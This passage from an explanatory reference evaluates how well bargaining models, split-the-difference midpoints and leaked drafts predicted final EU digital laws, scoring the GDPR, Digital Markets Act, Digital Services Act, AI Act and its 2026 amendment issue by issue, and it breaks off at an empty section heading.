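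Kesten Green, who published on forecasting conflicts in 2002, objected that the government analysts who supplied the model's inputs were also right about 90% of the time, which would mean the model added nothing. Bueno de Mesquita answers that Green left out another part of the same evaluation, in which Feder counted how often forecasts hit the "bull's eye". The model did so in about 60% of cases, twice as often as the analysts, and it was right when the two disagreed.

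The reply rightly compares the model with the people who knew the most about each case, but it does not specify how close a forecast had to be to count as a hit or how the evaluators chose the cases. The 90% figure is weak evidence of skill, because somebody who predicted that every EU proposal settled between 2019 and 2024 would become law would also have been right in roughly 90% of cases.

The CIA figure is also consistent with the average miss of 30 points in the EU contest, because a forecast can get the direction right and still be far from the outcome. For an AI law, the size of the miss is the more useful measure, since most people can already guess the direction.

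### Forecasts made before the event

All the contests above used negotiations that had already ended. The specialists who placed the actors on the scale usually reported the outcome too, so many of them must have known who had won. They may have remembered the winner's position as more reasonable or the loser's as less firm, which would make the models look more accurate than they are. They also knew which disputes had turned out to matter, while a forecaster has to pick the disputes in advance.

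Bargaining models are rarely tested on negotiations that are still open. Bueno de Mesquita wrote in *Decision-Making Models, Rigor and New Puzzles* that even comparisons of accuracy after the event are "exceptionally rare" in political science. The best examples of advance forecasts come from climate talks. According to Climate Home News' *‘Predictioneers’ forecast Paris climate talks outcome with game theory*, Frans Stokman, co-creator of the position exchange model, predicted before the 2009 Copenhagen summit that it would produce a weak, voluntary agreement. The summit failed to secure a binding one.

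Sprinz, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2016) ran a more careful test in *Predicting Paris*. They made forecasts before the 2015 Paris climate summit and compared them afterwards with the agreed texts. They used an exchange model, Bueno de Mesquita's newer model and a survey of experts. The two models did not differ significantly in accuracy. Combining the experts' predictions gave significantly better forecasts than relying on individual experts.

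Climate Home News reported some of the survey's answers before the summit. Of the 39 experts, 66% expected the agreement to require climate finance from developed countries and invite it from developing ones, which is close to what the Paris Agreement does. They were far less certain about the 2050 goal, where the most popular option had only 29% support. A forecaster can tell from a share this low that the question is open, which a single point on a scale would not show.

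Paris was a negotiation among nearly 200 countries with no majority voting, so the forecasting errors there do not carry over to EU laws. Someone forecasting an AI law can still use the method by asking several people who follow the file to predict each disputed point, combining their answers, and comparing the result with the weighted average of the positions. If the two differ widely, that is a reason to look at the issue again before settling on a forecast.

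DEU IV, which covers the 2019–2024 term, would allow a better test of the models on recent laws. Bicchi and Arregui recorded final outcomes as well as positions, so researchers could run the compromise model with Parliament's political groups as separate actors. But DEU IV also relies on interviews, so the problem of hindsight remains. Until someone tests the models on EU files that are still open, a forecaster should expect errors on contested issues in an AI law to be at least as large as the 24 to 27 points found for codecision with a qualified majority.

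## Earlier EU digital laws: what their drafts predicted

The researchers in those contests relied on experts to place each position on a scale. Some legal provisions already contain a number, such as a maximum fine, so anyone can measure how far the outcome was from each side's demand. Four digital laws from before the AI Act allow a small test of this kind: the GDPR of 2016, the Copyright Directive of 2019, and, from 2022, the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, which covers how platforms handle illegal content.

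### Splitting the difference

In the table, the Council's mandate is at 0 and Parliament's at 100. A forecaster who knew only the two mandates could guess the midpoint, 50.

| Provision | Commission proposal | Council mandate | Parliament mandate | Final law | Outcome on the scale | Midpoint missed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, top fine as share of turnover | 2% | 2% | 5% | 4% | 67 | 17 |
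| GDPR, top fine as fixed amount | €1m | €1m | €100m | €20m | 19 | 31 |
| Digital Markets Act, turnover threshold | €6.5bn | €6.5bn | €8bn | €7.5bn | 67 | 17 |
| Digital Markets Act, market value threshold | €65bn | €65bn | €80bn | €75bn | 67 | 17 |
| Copyright Directive, press publishers' right over online reuse of their articles | 20 years | 1 year | 5 years | 2 years | 25 | 25 |

The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2015), a four-column document of 20 November 2015, gives the opening figures for the GDPR. Article 83 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the GDPR itself, gives the final ones. The Digital Markets Act thresholds help decide which companies count as "gatekeepers" with special duties. The law firm Freshfields (2022) reported that these thresholds rose between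 the Commission's proposal and the final law.

The midpoint between the Council's and Parliament's figures missed by 21 points on average, slightly less than the 24 to 27 points for bargaining models under the same procedure. Always choosing the Council's figure would have missed by 49 points, and always choosing Parliament's by 51. The Commission's proposal did not have the right number in any row, and including it in the average with equal weight made the forecast worse in four of the five rows.

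Three of the outcomes were closer to Parliament's figure, even though the Council had kept the Commission's figure in each case. Large studies of legal texts, by contrast, find a modest lean towards the Council. An outcome closer to Parliament's figure was not necessarily stricter. On the Digital Markets Act, Parliament wanted higher thresholds, which would have covered fewer companies.

The table's five rows amount to about three independent outcomes, because the two Digital Markets Act thresholds moved in step and negotiators settled the two GDPR figures together. All five numbers ended between the mandates, but this would not be very surprising even if most disputed numbers ended outside them. If only 37% fell between the mandates, three independent outcomes would still all do so about one time in twenty. The table also covers only well-known laws that passed, and it leaves out disputes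 that did not come down to a number. It can therefore show that final numbers sometimes fall between the mandates, but not how often they do.

The drafts of the GDPR did not predict its default age for parental consent. The Commission and Parliament both wanted parental consent for online services offered to children under 13, and the Council's mandate named no age. The final law set the age at 16 and let national governments set it as low as 13.

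The plain midpoint did worst on the two rows where one mandate's figure was several times the other's. A forecaster can instead use the geometric mean, which is the square root of the two figures multiplied together. For the fixed fine this gives €10 million, which is closer to the final €20 million than the plain midpoint of €50.5 million. For the publishers' right it gives 2.2 years, close to the final two. The method does slightly worse than the plain midpoint on the other three rows. Because the two successes were found after the outcomes were known, they justify only testing the method on other files.

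Using an early figure can also make a forecast less accurate. Parliament's rapporteur on the Digital Markets Act, Andreas Schwab, first suggested a market value threshold of €100 billion. Using that as Parliament's position would have put the midpoint at €82.5 billion, €7.5 billion above the final threshold. Using the €80 billion in Parliament's mandate put it at €72.5 billion, €2.5 billion below the final threshold.

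Even the figures in a draft need some interpretation. The Council's mandate on the GDPR capped fines at €1 million "or, in case of an undertaking," 2% of turnover. Read literally, this meant that a company with a turnover of €10 million could be fined at most €200,000. Parliament's text added "whichever is higher", and the final law kept those words, so the same company now faces a maximum of €20 million. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €2 billion, against €1 billion in the Council's version. The added wording therefore matters more to a small company than the dispute over percentages. The AI Act later used a similar formula for its fines.

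Some numbers did not change during negotiations. The Digital Services Act puts its strictest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, as the Commission had proposed. Neither Parliament nor the Council asked for a different figure, so a forecast that copied the proposal would have got the threshold right.

### The GDPR's fourth column, 25 days before the deal

Negotiators agreed on the GDPR on 15 December 2015. In the four-column document of 20 November, the compromise column still set the top fine at 2% or €1 million and the fine for less serious breaches at 1% or €500,000. The final law doubled both percentages and multiplied both fixed amounts by 20.

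The same column was much better on the structure of the fines. The Commission and the Council had started with three tiers and Parliament with one. The column had two, as does the final law, although none of the opening texts did. However, the column put unlawful transfers of data to countries outside the EU in the lower tier, while the final law has them in the top tier, as the Commission and the Council had originally wanted. Comparing the column with the mandates would have shown that it departed from two opening texts on this point, which might therefore still change.

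The cells with the fine levels were labelled "Presidency suggestion", meaning Parliament had not agreed to them. Other cells, including the list of 11 factors that regulators must weigh when they set a fine, were labelled "Tentative agreement in trilogue". Nine of these factors came from the Council's mandate, and the other two, cooperation with the regulator and the categories of data affected, were in Parliament's. Ten reached the final law with only small changes in wording. The last, a general reference to other relevant circumstances, gained the financial benefits of breaking the rules as an example, taken from Parliament's list.

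But the labels were an imperfect guide. A presidency suggestion to let each country decide whether regulators can fine public authorities became law almost word for word. Another suggestion limited the total fine for several breaches to the maximum for the most serious one. The final law kept this limit but applied it only to "the same or linked processing operations", so a company can still face separate fines.

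Parliament also gave up a protection for companies that held a "European Data Protection Seal", an official certificate. Its mandate would have allowed regulators to fine these companies only for intentional or negligent breaches. In the final law, approved certification is one of the 11 factors regulators consider when deciding on fines. The Council's mandate already contained this weaker version, so a forecaster could have found the eventual compromise there.

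Earlier Council papers were useful on some points and misleading on others. In April 2015, the presidency told governments that Denmark had constitutional problems with letting a regulator impose fines, according to a Council of the European Union note with the same title as the November document. Two months later, the Council's mandate let countries in this position rely on criminal penalties instead. Under the November column, national courts would impose the fines, and the final law kept that solution with added safeguards. Denmark's objection showed eight months ahead that the law would need a special arrangement, but not which one.

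The same note gave governments the options of accepting the Commission's figures for fines or lowering them, perhaps by a third or a half, but not of raising them. A forecaster who read only Council papers would therefore have got the direction of change wrong, although Parliament's demand for 5% was already public. Its civil liberties committee had approved the text containing that demand in October 2013, and the full Parliament adopted it unchanged in March 2014 by 621 votes to 10, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *European Parliament Adopts Draft General Data Protection Regulation* (2014).

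Council drafts of the GDPR also named the governments that objected to particular passages. The law firm Osborne Clarke (2015) counted 497 footnotes recording reservations and objections in a draft that leaked in December 2014, three years after the proposal process began. These footnotes help a forecaster identify disputes, but a government can easily enter a reservation, so the number of footnotes is weak evidence of how hard a government will bargain.

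### The leaked GDPR draft of 2011

In December 2011, about seven weeks before the Commission published its proposal, the civil liberties group Statewatch released an internal draft. The draft had already reached the stage at which the Commission's departments comment on each other's texts. The table takes the draft's provisions from *A first glimpse of the new General Data Protection Regulation*, a summary by the law firm CMS, and *Brief overview of the leaked EU Data Protection Regulation* (2011) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. *First Look* (Casanova, Long and colleagues, 2011) also reported the 5% fine.

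| Provision | Leaked draft, 2011 | Proposal, January 2012 | Final law, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top fine | 5% or €1m | 2% or €1m | 4% or €20m |
| Parental consent needed below age | 18 | 13 | 16, or down to 13 if a country chooses |
| Reporting a data breach to the regulator | 24 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
| Staff above which a company needs a data protection officer | 250 | 250 | No staff threshold |
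| Barrier to demands for data from foreign authorities | Yes | No | Yes, in a different form |

On the percentage fine, the age of consent and the foreign demands, the final law was closer to the leaked draft than to the official proposal. On the other two provisions, the leak and the proposal matched each other but not the final law. The ages are only roughly comparable, because the leaked rule covered children's consent in general, while the later rule covers only online services. In countries that chose 13, the proposal was also the better forecast of the age that applies.

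The draft changed between the leak and the proposal partly because outsiders had read it. The US Department of Commerce lobbied the Commission with phone calls from senior officials and an "informal note", according to EDRi's *US lobbying against draft Data Protection Regulation* (2011). After the proposal came out, EDRi wrote that some provisions seemed to have been "watered down or downgraded" because of lobbying by foreign governments and industries. EDRi was campaigning for stricter rules, but a comparison of the texts supports its account of the fine and the barrier to foreign demands.

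That barrier, Article 42 of the leaked draft, later returned because newspapers revealed mass surveillance by foreign intelligence services in 2013, which nobody could have foreseen from a draft. Parliament's committee responded by requiring companies to get a regulator's permission before handing data to a non-EU country and to inform the person concerned, as Telecompaper's *EU Parliament approves tougher data protection regulation* reported. The final law has neither requirement. Its Article 48 recognises foreign orders to hand over data only if they rest on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance, but other legal grounds for a transfer remain available.

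A forecaster can therefore use a leaked draft even after the official proposal replaces it. Provisions that the Commission removed under pressure already have draft text and known supporters, and Parliament can bring them back. The GDPR does not show how often this happens, but it is a good reason to keep a list of removed provisions.

### Provisions that appeared late

The Digital Services Act gained an article during its trilogues that was in neither Parliament's mandate nor the Council's. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, after both mandates were settled. The negotiators then added a crisis mechanism, which lets the Commission require very large platforms to assess and reduce their part in a serious threat to public security or public health. Forecasters could not have predicted the article by comparing the opening texts, although those following the news in March might have expected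 some response to the war.

Most late additions are smaller. The leaked four-column document for the Digital Markets Act, the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), includes two recitals with text only in the fourth column. One lets the Commission ask standards bodies to develop technical standards for duties such as data portability. The other, on protecting whistleblowers, spells out the legal consequences of a demand in Parliament's mandate, so text that appears only in the fourth column is not always a new idea.

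The document is dated 8 April 2022, two weeks after the political deal, which negotiators reached in their fourth round of talks, according to Agence Europe's *DMA designation thresholds and interoperability at heart of provisional agreement*. It came too late to help forecast the deal, but it shows how the negotiators combined the mandates. Counting the "Text Origin" labels that name an institution would exaggerate that institution's success. For example, Parliament wanted to add "privacy and security standards, fair competition" to a recital on the harm that gatekeepers cause. Only "fair competition" was added, but the label still credits Parliament.

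Parliament wanted the Digital Markets Act to cover web browsers, virtual assistants and connected televisions. HSF Kramer's *EU legislators reach agreement on Digital Markets Act* (2022) reported that the deal included browsers and assistants but not televisions. For a list like this, a forecaster needs a separate probability for each item, because a single position on a scale, such as 67 out of 100, would not show which item negotiators dropped.

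The Council's mandate had a recital that allowed the Commission to issue guidelines on "different procedural aspects" of the law. The fourth column drops the word "procedural", which extends the recital from procedure to the substance of what gatekeepers must do. This one-word deletion may be among the more important changes in the document.

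## The AI Act, issue by issue: drafts against the final text

The AI Act allows a broader test of forecasting than the few numbers in earlier digital laws do. Its negotiators argued mostly about who must do what, and a draft survives from every stage of the talks.

### The versions and their dates

A draft of the Commission's proposal leaked about a week before the official version of 21 April 2021. Governments then took more than 19 months to agree on a mandate. According to the Council of the European Union's *General approach* (2022), the Slovenian presidency rewrote the first seven articles, the French presidency presented the first complete compromise on 17 June 2022, and the Czech presidency produced three more before the final version. Ambassadors accepted that version unanimously on 18 November 2022, and ministers adopted it on 6 December. Parliament's two rapporteurs presented a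 draft report in April 2022, and the plenary adopted Parliament's mandate on 14 June 2023.

The Council of the European Union's *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (2024) gives the dates of the trilogues. In four meetings between June and October 2023, negotiators settled the less controversial parts, the measures to support innovation and the method for classifying systems as high-risk. Ambassadors revised the Council's mandate on 29 November and 1 December, and the last trilogue ran from 6 to 8 December. A forecaster who relied on the three opening texts was therefore using a Council position that governments revised about a week before the deal.

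The full text leaked on 22 January 2024. Parliament approved it on 13 March and the Council on 21 May, and the presidents signed it on 13 June, according to European Sources Online.

### Ten disputes in four texts

The table compares the Commission's proposal, the European Parliament's amendments, the Council's general approach and the published law, the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). Parliament printed the first two side by side. "Deployers" are organisations that use an AI system, and "foundation models" was Parliament's name for general-purpose models.

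| Issue | Commission, 2021 | Council, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Final law, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of an AI system | Software built with listed techniques, including statistical ones | Only machine learning and logic-based approaches | Machine-based system with some autonomy, no list | Close to Parliament's, with a recital excluding simple software |
| Live facial recognition by police | Ban with exceptions | Ban with reworded exceptions | Full ban | Ban with exceptions and more safeguards |
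| Emotion recognition | Duty to inform people | Duty to inform people | Ban in policing, border control, workplaces and education | Ban in workplaces and education |
| Exemption from high-risk status | None | If the system's output is "purely accessory" to a decision | If there is no significant risk, and regulators may object | If there is no significant risk, and the provider documents and registers this |
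| Fundamental-rights impact assessment | None | None | Nearly all deployers of listed high-risk systems | Public bodies, private providers of public services, some banks and insurers |
| Duties on general-purpose models | None | Some high-risk rules, through a later implementing act | Direct duties on all foundation models | Basic duties for all, more for the most capable |
| Computing threshold for systemic risk | None | None | Guidelines on "large training runs" | 10²⁵ operations |
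| Open-source exemption | None | None | AI components, but not foundation models | Most systems, and some duties on models |
| Top fine | 6% of turnover or €30m | 6% or €30m | 7% or €40m | 7% or €35m |
| Start of most rules after entry into force | 24 months | 36 months | 24 months | 24 months |

The Commission's draft would have let police use facial recognition to search for suspects of crimes punishable by at least three years in prison. The final law raises that minimum to four years, as the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya shows, and adds oversight and reporting duties. Its bans took effect after six months, sooner than in any opening text, while high-risk systems built into regulated products had 36 months to comply.

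### Scoring four simple forecasts

The scores in the next table are this reference's own coding. They move in steps of 25 because judgements about legal texts are not precise enough for finer ones. On each issue, 0 and 100 mark the two options furthest apart among the opening texts and the final law. A high score doesn't always mean a stricter rule.

| Issue | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 100 | Commission | Council | Parliament | Final law |
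|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Rests on named techniques | No named techniques | 0 | 0 | 100 | 75 |
| Police facial recognition | Allowed for listed purposes | Full ban | 0 | 0 | 100 | 25 |
| Emotion recognition | No ban | Ban in four areas | 0 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| High-risk exemption | Exemption without an outside check | No exemption | 100 | 0 | 50 | 25 |
| Impact assessment | No duty | Duty for nearly all deployers | 0 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
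| General-purpose models | No duties | Full duties for all models | 0 | 25 | 100 | 50 |
| Computing threshold | None | A number with legal effect | 0 | 0 | 25 | 100 |
| Open source | No exemption | Exemption reaches systems and models | 0 | 0 | 75 | 100 |
| Top fine | 6% | 7% | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Start date | 36 months | 24 months | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Several scores are debatable. The presidency described the final impact assessment to ambassadors as a "light version" that is relatively easy to comply with, which would justify a score of 25. But the duty still covers public bodies and many private companies, and the presidency had a reason to play it down, because it needed governments to approve the deal. The definition of AI gets 75 because it follows Parliament's approach but excludes simple software, as the Council had wanted to do with its narrower list of techniques.

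Four simple forecasts then produce these average misses.

| Forecast | All ten issues | Without computing threshold and open source |
|---|---|---|
| Commission text stands | 62.5 | 53 |
| Council text wins | 65 | 56 |
| Parliament text wins | 37.5 | 34 |
| Midpoint of the two mandates | 31 | 20 |

The final rules on the computing threshold and open source went beyond all three opening texts. On the other eight issues, the midpoint missed the outcome by 20 points on average, close to the 21 points on the earlier digital laws. It matched the outcome exactly on emotion recognition, the high-risk exemption and the impact assessment.

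This is weaker support for the midpoint than it looks. Guessing 50 on every issue would have missed by an average of 27.5 points across all ten issues and 22 across the eight, so there is no evidence here that the midpoint improves on a blind guess. The coder also knew the outcomes, and on two issues the outcome set one end of the scale, so nobody could have drawn those two scales in advance.

Parliament's text predicted the final law much better than the Council's did, whereas large studies find a modest lean towards the Council. Coding alone is unlikely to explain this, because reversing the order would require moving the final law one step towards the Council on at least six of the ten issues. The choice of issues is a more likely reason. On most of them, Parliament wanted to add something to the proposal and the Council did not, so even a partial success for Parliament counts against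 the Council.

A different ten issues would have favoured the Council. The presidency's note of January 2024 lists several points on which the Council kept its position or most of it:

- the exclusion of national security from the law
- exceptions for police, including from the usual checks before a system is used
- rules for testing high-risk systems in real-world conditions
- each government's freedom to appoint more than one supervisory authority.

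The note also records the Council's concessions. To keep the police exceptions, the Council accepted that data protection authorities, or bodies that meet similar conditions, would supervise high-risk systems in law enforcement. To keep an urgency procedure that lets police use a system without a judge's authorisation, it restored the Commission's control over such authorisations, which the Council's mandate had deleted. A forecast made one issue at a time cannot show these trades between provisions.

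The Council also scored low because its opening mandate was old. The presidency's note compares the deal with the mandate as ambassadors revised it in late November and early December on four issues: police facial recognition, emotion recognition, the impact assessment and the top fine. On these issues, the opening mandate missed by 56 points on average. The revised mandate missed by an average of 12.5, as it was right on the first three and 50 points off on the fine. Ambassadors revised it with a likely deal in view, so it was partly a forecast itself, and few outsiders could have seen it in time.

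### The fines

The fines are the best case for the midpoint because they are already numbers, so nobody has to judge where each position falls on a scale. The Council's general approach kept the Commission's amounts for large companies and added lower caps for small ones.

| Breach | Council | Parliament | Midpoint | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | €30m or 6% | €40m or 7% | €35m or 6.5% | €35m or 7% |
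| Most other duties | €20m or 4% | €10m or 2% | €15m or 3% | €15m or 3% |
| Incorrect information to authorities | €10m or 2% | €5m or 1% | €7.5m or 1.5% | €7.5m or 1% |

The midpoint exactly matched four of the six fine figures in the final law and was half a percentage point off on the other two, where the law adopted Parliament's figure. Parliament wanted higher fines for banned practices and lower ones for lesser breaches, and it got part of both. The final law dropped Parliament's separate tier of €20 million or 4% for breaches of the rules on data and transparency, which complicates the comparison.

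In its revised mandate, the Council had already moved to €35 million or 6.5% for banned practices, the exact midpoint. The negotiators then raised the percentage to 7%. The increase affects only companies with a turnover above €500 million, since 7% of a smaller turnover is less than €35 million. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, it raises the maximum fine from €3.25 billion to €3.5 billion.

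### Why every forecast missed on general-purpose models

The largest miss was on the computing threshold, where the four forecasts were between 75 and 100 points off. The Commission had written its proposal around the intended purpose of an AI system, such as sorting job applications. A model that can write, translate and program has no single purpose, and the proposal had no rules for it.

Council drafts gave an early sign that such rules were coming. The French Council Presidency (2022) proposed a definition of general-purpose AI systems and duties tailored to them, including a duty to cooperate with companies that build on such systems. Governments discussed this text on 17 May 2022 (Agence Europe, *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*), six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The general approach went further by applying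 some of the high-risk requirements to these systems, but left the details to an implementing act so that governments would keep the final say.

ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022, six days before ministers adopted the general approach, which was too late for them to take account of it. Parliament still had half a year to work on its mandate and added an article on foundation models. Mondaq's *EU AI Act foundation models and almost at the finish line* connects the article to ChatGPT. Under Parliament's text, developers would have had to reduce foreseeable risks with the help of independent experts, check their training data, run a quality management system and register each model in an EU database. These duties would also have applied to open-source models.

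In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and wanted developers to regulate themselves through codes of conduct. Blocking a law in the Council takes at least four governments representing more than 35% of the EU's population. The three countries had well over that share but needed one more government. The final text kept the duties but made them lighter, as a forecaster could have inferred from this opposition.

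The presidency sent ambassadors a merged proposal on 28 November. The note from the Council of the EU does not name the three governments, but its description of the text as containing "only very limited obligations" seems meant to reassure them. Developers could show compliance by following codes of practice. They would have extra duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. A model would qualify if its training used more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) or if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to it.

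Ten days later, the negotiators agreed on 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Council's figure, so the rule covers more models. Neither of the original mandates contained a number. According to the presidency's January note, the result is above what Parliament "initially wanted" in the talks and below the Council's 10²⁶, but the note does not give Parliament's figure. If it was 10²⁴, the geometric mean of the two demands is exactly 10²⁵, while the arithmetic mean is about 5 × 10²⁵. This would match the GDPR's fixed fine, which the geometric mean also predicted better.

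The idea of a computing threshold had appeared before December. Parliament's mandate defined "large training runs" as those needing computing resources above "a very high threshold", and it required a new EU AI Office to issue guidelines on what that threshold was. A US executive order of 30 October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. From these two texts, a forecaster could have given a computing threshold a fair chance of appearing in the law, with 10²⁶ as the most likely number. The final Act set the threshold at 10²⁵, a tenth of that.

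One of Parliament's model rules survived in recognisable form. Parliament's mandate required a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the copyrighted data used in training. The November text and the final law kept that phrase but extended the summary to all content used for training. A forecast that copied Parliament's clause would have predicted the right duty but too narrow a scope.

Comparing opening texts failed on these models because the negotiations took so long. The deal came almost 32 months after the proposal, and the product that changed the debate appeared in month 19. Similarly, negotiators added a crisis mechanism to the Digital Services Act after Russia invaded Ukraine. Forecasts of rules on fast-changing technology should therefore assign some probability to an outcome that is in none of the drafts, and more the longer the talks are likely to last.

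### What observers expected in autumn 2023

Few public forecasts from that autumn are precise enough to score. In June, Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023) reported that the Act was expected to become law around December 2023 or January 2024. Negotiators reached a political deal in December, but the Act did not appear in the Official Journal until July 2024, so forecasters should specify which date they are predicting.

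Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023) took a more unusual approach, publishing the three opening texts side by side in September with a fourth column of compromise wording that an AI system generated from them. This automated version of the midpoint has the same weakness. The three texts contained no computing threshold with legal effect, so a compromise built from them had no figure to use.

The presidency's proposal of 28 November is the most useful text to score, although it was written for negotiation rather than as a prediction. Scoring it shows how much can still change in the last ten days of negotiation.

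| Point | Presidency text, 28 November | Agreed text |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| 10,000 business users | Automatic trigger for systemic risk | One of the criteria for a Commission decision |
| Changing the threshold | Implementing act | Delegated act |
| Evaluating the model | All general-purpose models | Only models with systemic risk |
| Technical documentation | All models | All models |
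| Copyright policy and training summary | All models | All models |
| Risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | Models with systemic risk | Models with systemic risk |
| Marking AI-generated output | Duty on model developers | Duty on providers of AI systems |
| Showing compliance | Codes of practice | Codes of practice, or common rules from the Commission if a code is inadequate |

The final text kept the basic structure of two levels of duties, codes of practice and a new AI Office inside the Commission. Three of the nine rows did not change. For the AI Act, a late presidency text was a good guide to which duties would exist but a poor one to who would have to meet them.

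Negotiators also lowered the threshold, which brought more models under the stricter rules, while freeing all other models from the duty to run evaluations. That looks like a trade, although the presidency didn't describe it as one in its notes. Someone who had noticed only that Parliament wanted stricter rules would have predicted the lower threshold but not the exemption.

The most informative part of the November note may be its questions to governments. The presidency asked whether they could accept

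- an exemption for open-source models without systemic risk
- a single contact point in each country
- delegated acts in some of six disputed places where the Council preferred implementing acts.

All three appeared in the deal at least in part. Open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from the documentation duties but not the copyright duties. Each country must name a contact point. Two powers, including the power to update the computing threshold, became delegated acts because lawyers concluded that no other option was possible. A presidency asks about flexibility where it expects to need it, so a forecaster who obtains such a note should treat each question as a likely concession.

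### The leak of January 2024

Until late January 2024, the public had only summaries of what the negotiators had agreed. Governments received the full text on 21 January, and the next day Luca Bertuzzi, technology editor of the news site Euractiv, published it as an 892-page four-column document. Laura Caroli, an adviser in Parliament, then posted a cleaner version of 258 pages, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act draft consolidated text leaked online*. The Belgian presidency sent governments its official text on 26 January, as Sidley's *Unofficial Final Text of EU AI Act Released* (2024) reports.

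Readers could therefore compare Bertuzzi's fourth column with Caroli's text, and four days later both with the official version.

On all ten issues in the scoring table, the leaked text gives the same result as the published law. Its errors were in practical details such as article numbers, which lawyers changed when they prepared the final version. Taylor Wessing (2024) had also warned that editors would still fill gaps.

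| Subject | January 2024 text | Published law |
|---|---|---|
| Police facial recognition | Article 5(1)(d) | Article 5(1)(h) |
| Impact assessment | Article 29a | Article 27 |
| General-purpose models | Articles 52a–52e | Articles 51–56 |
| Fines | Article 71 | Article 99 |
| Application dates | Article 85 | Article 113 |

The changes to the annex numbering were more misleading. In the leaked January text, Annex II listed the EU's product-safety laws, which determine whether AI built into a product counts as high-risk. In the published law, that list is Annex I, and Annex II lists the crimes for which police may use live facial recognition. A company that based its compliance plan on the leak and didn't update the reference would have cited the list of crimes instead of the product-safety laws.

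The leaked text also set deadlines in months after entry into force, so nobody could calculate the dates until the law was published in July. The rules for most high-risk systems were then due to apply from 2 August 2026. The 2026 amendment has since postponed them to 2 December 2027, four months later than even the Council's 36-month deadline would have been.

The leak was a better guide to the text than to the politics. Irish Legal News' *Text of EU's historic AI Act leaked* repeated a Euractiv report that France was pushing to delay the ambassadors' vote of 2 February. The vote went ahead that day, and all 27 governments endorsed the text, according to White & Case's *The pre-final text of the EU's AI Act leaked online* (2024). France may have wanted changes or only more time, but lawmakers rarely change a closed deal, so reports of late resistance were a weak reason to expect different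 wording.

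## The 2026 amendment of the AI Act: from leaked draft to law in eight months

The Digital Omnibus on AI appeared in the Official Journal eight months after it was proposed and nine days before the AI Act's high-risk rules would have started to apply. Almost every stage has a public text or detailed summary, so a forecaster can check when each provision first became predictable.

In the table, the leak column is based on law firms and news reports. The proposal and mandate columns are based on a briefing by the European Parliamentary Research Service, and the last column is based on the law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

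| Provision | Leak, early November 2025 | Proposal, 19 November 2025 | Mandates, March 2026 | Law, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of rules for stand-alone high-risk systems | Reports conflict | When support is ready, 2 December 2027 at the latest | Both: 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI literacy of staff | Not reported | No duty on companies | Parliament: weaker duty | Weaker duty |
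| Registering systems that providers judge not to be high-risk | Dropped, by one report | Dropped | Both: kept in simpler form | Kept in simpler form |
| Relief for mid-sized firms | Yes | Yes | Both: yes | Yes |
| AI in products under safety laws | No exemption reported | No exemption | Parliament: leave it to product laws. Council: guidance | Machinery leaves, other products may get partial exemptions |
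| AI Office | Supervises more systems | Supervises more systems | Council: adds exceptions | Supervises more systems, with exceptions |
| Apps that make sexualised deepfakes | Nothing | Nothing | Both: ban | Ban |

### What the leak got right and wrong

The German news site netzpolitik.org published the drafts, according to datenrecht.ch's *Omnibus I und II zur Vereinfachung des EU-Digitalrechts* (2025). CMS's *LEAKED* (2025) summarised the AI draft on 10 November. The draft would extend the Act's relief for small companies to "small mid-caps", which have roughly 250 to 749 employees. The AI Office would supervise AI systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, as well as systems built into very large platforms and search engines. The draft would also let companies process sensitive personal data to detect bias. All of this became law in some form, so a forecaster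 could have predicted the outline from the leak.

The leak was a poor guide to the delay for high-risk systems, the change that mattered most to companies. CMS listed no such delay, and Table.Media's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) reported on the same day that there would be no "stop-the-clock" for the AI Act. But two days earlier, The Irish Times' *EU set to water down landmark AI Act* (2025) had reported that the Commission was considering a one-year "grace period" for companies that broke the high-risk rules. Both accounts may be right, because a pause in penalties leaves the start date of the duties unchanged. Nine days after Table.Media's article, the Commission proposed postponing the start date by up to 16 months.

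Forecasters had reasons to doubt the draft. Business groups had asked for a new timeline in a consultation that closed on 14 October, and the technical standards companies needed were late. The Irish Times wrote that the draft could still change, and a Commission spokesperson said nobody had taken a decision, according to Particle News' *EU weighs targeted delays to AI Act as draft outlines grace periods*. A forecaster who took the one-year pause as a sign of how much relief the Commission was considering would have guessed August 2027, four months before the date in the law.

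The leaked draft gave providers until August 2027 to mark AI-generated content, but the proposal cut this to February 2027 and the final law to 2 December 2026. According to Slaughter and May's *AI Act changes*, the leaked draft would also have suspended penalties for systems launched after August 2026, but the Commission dropped that provision. The leaked draft therefore offered too much relief here and too little on the earlier point, so a forecaster could not have corrected it by assuming that the Commission would become more generous or less generous overall.

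Even the relief for mid-caps changed in its details. Under the law, a mid-cap's maximum fine for most breaches is the lower of the fixed amount and the percentage of turnover, while a large company faces the higher. A mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million therefore faces a maximum fine of €3 million instead of €15 million. The relief does not apply to the banned practices, for which the same firm still risks €35 million. Parliament's committees had asked for minor changes on fines, so the mandate was a sign that this part of the proposal could change.

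### What both mandates shared

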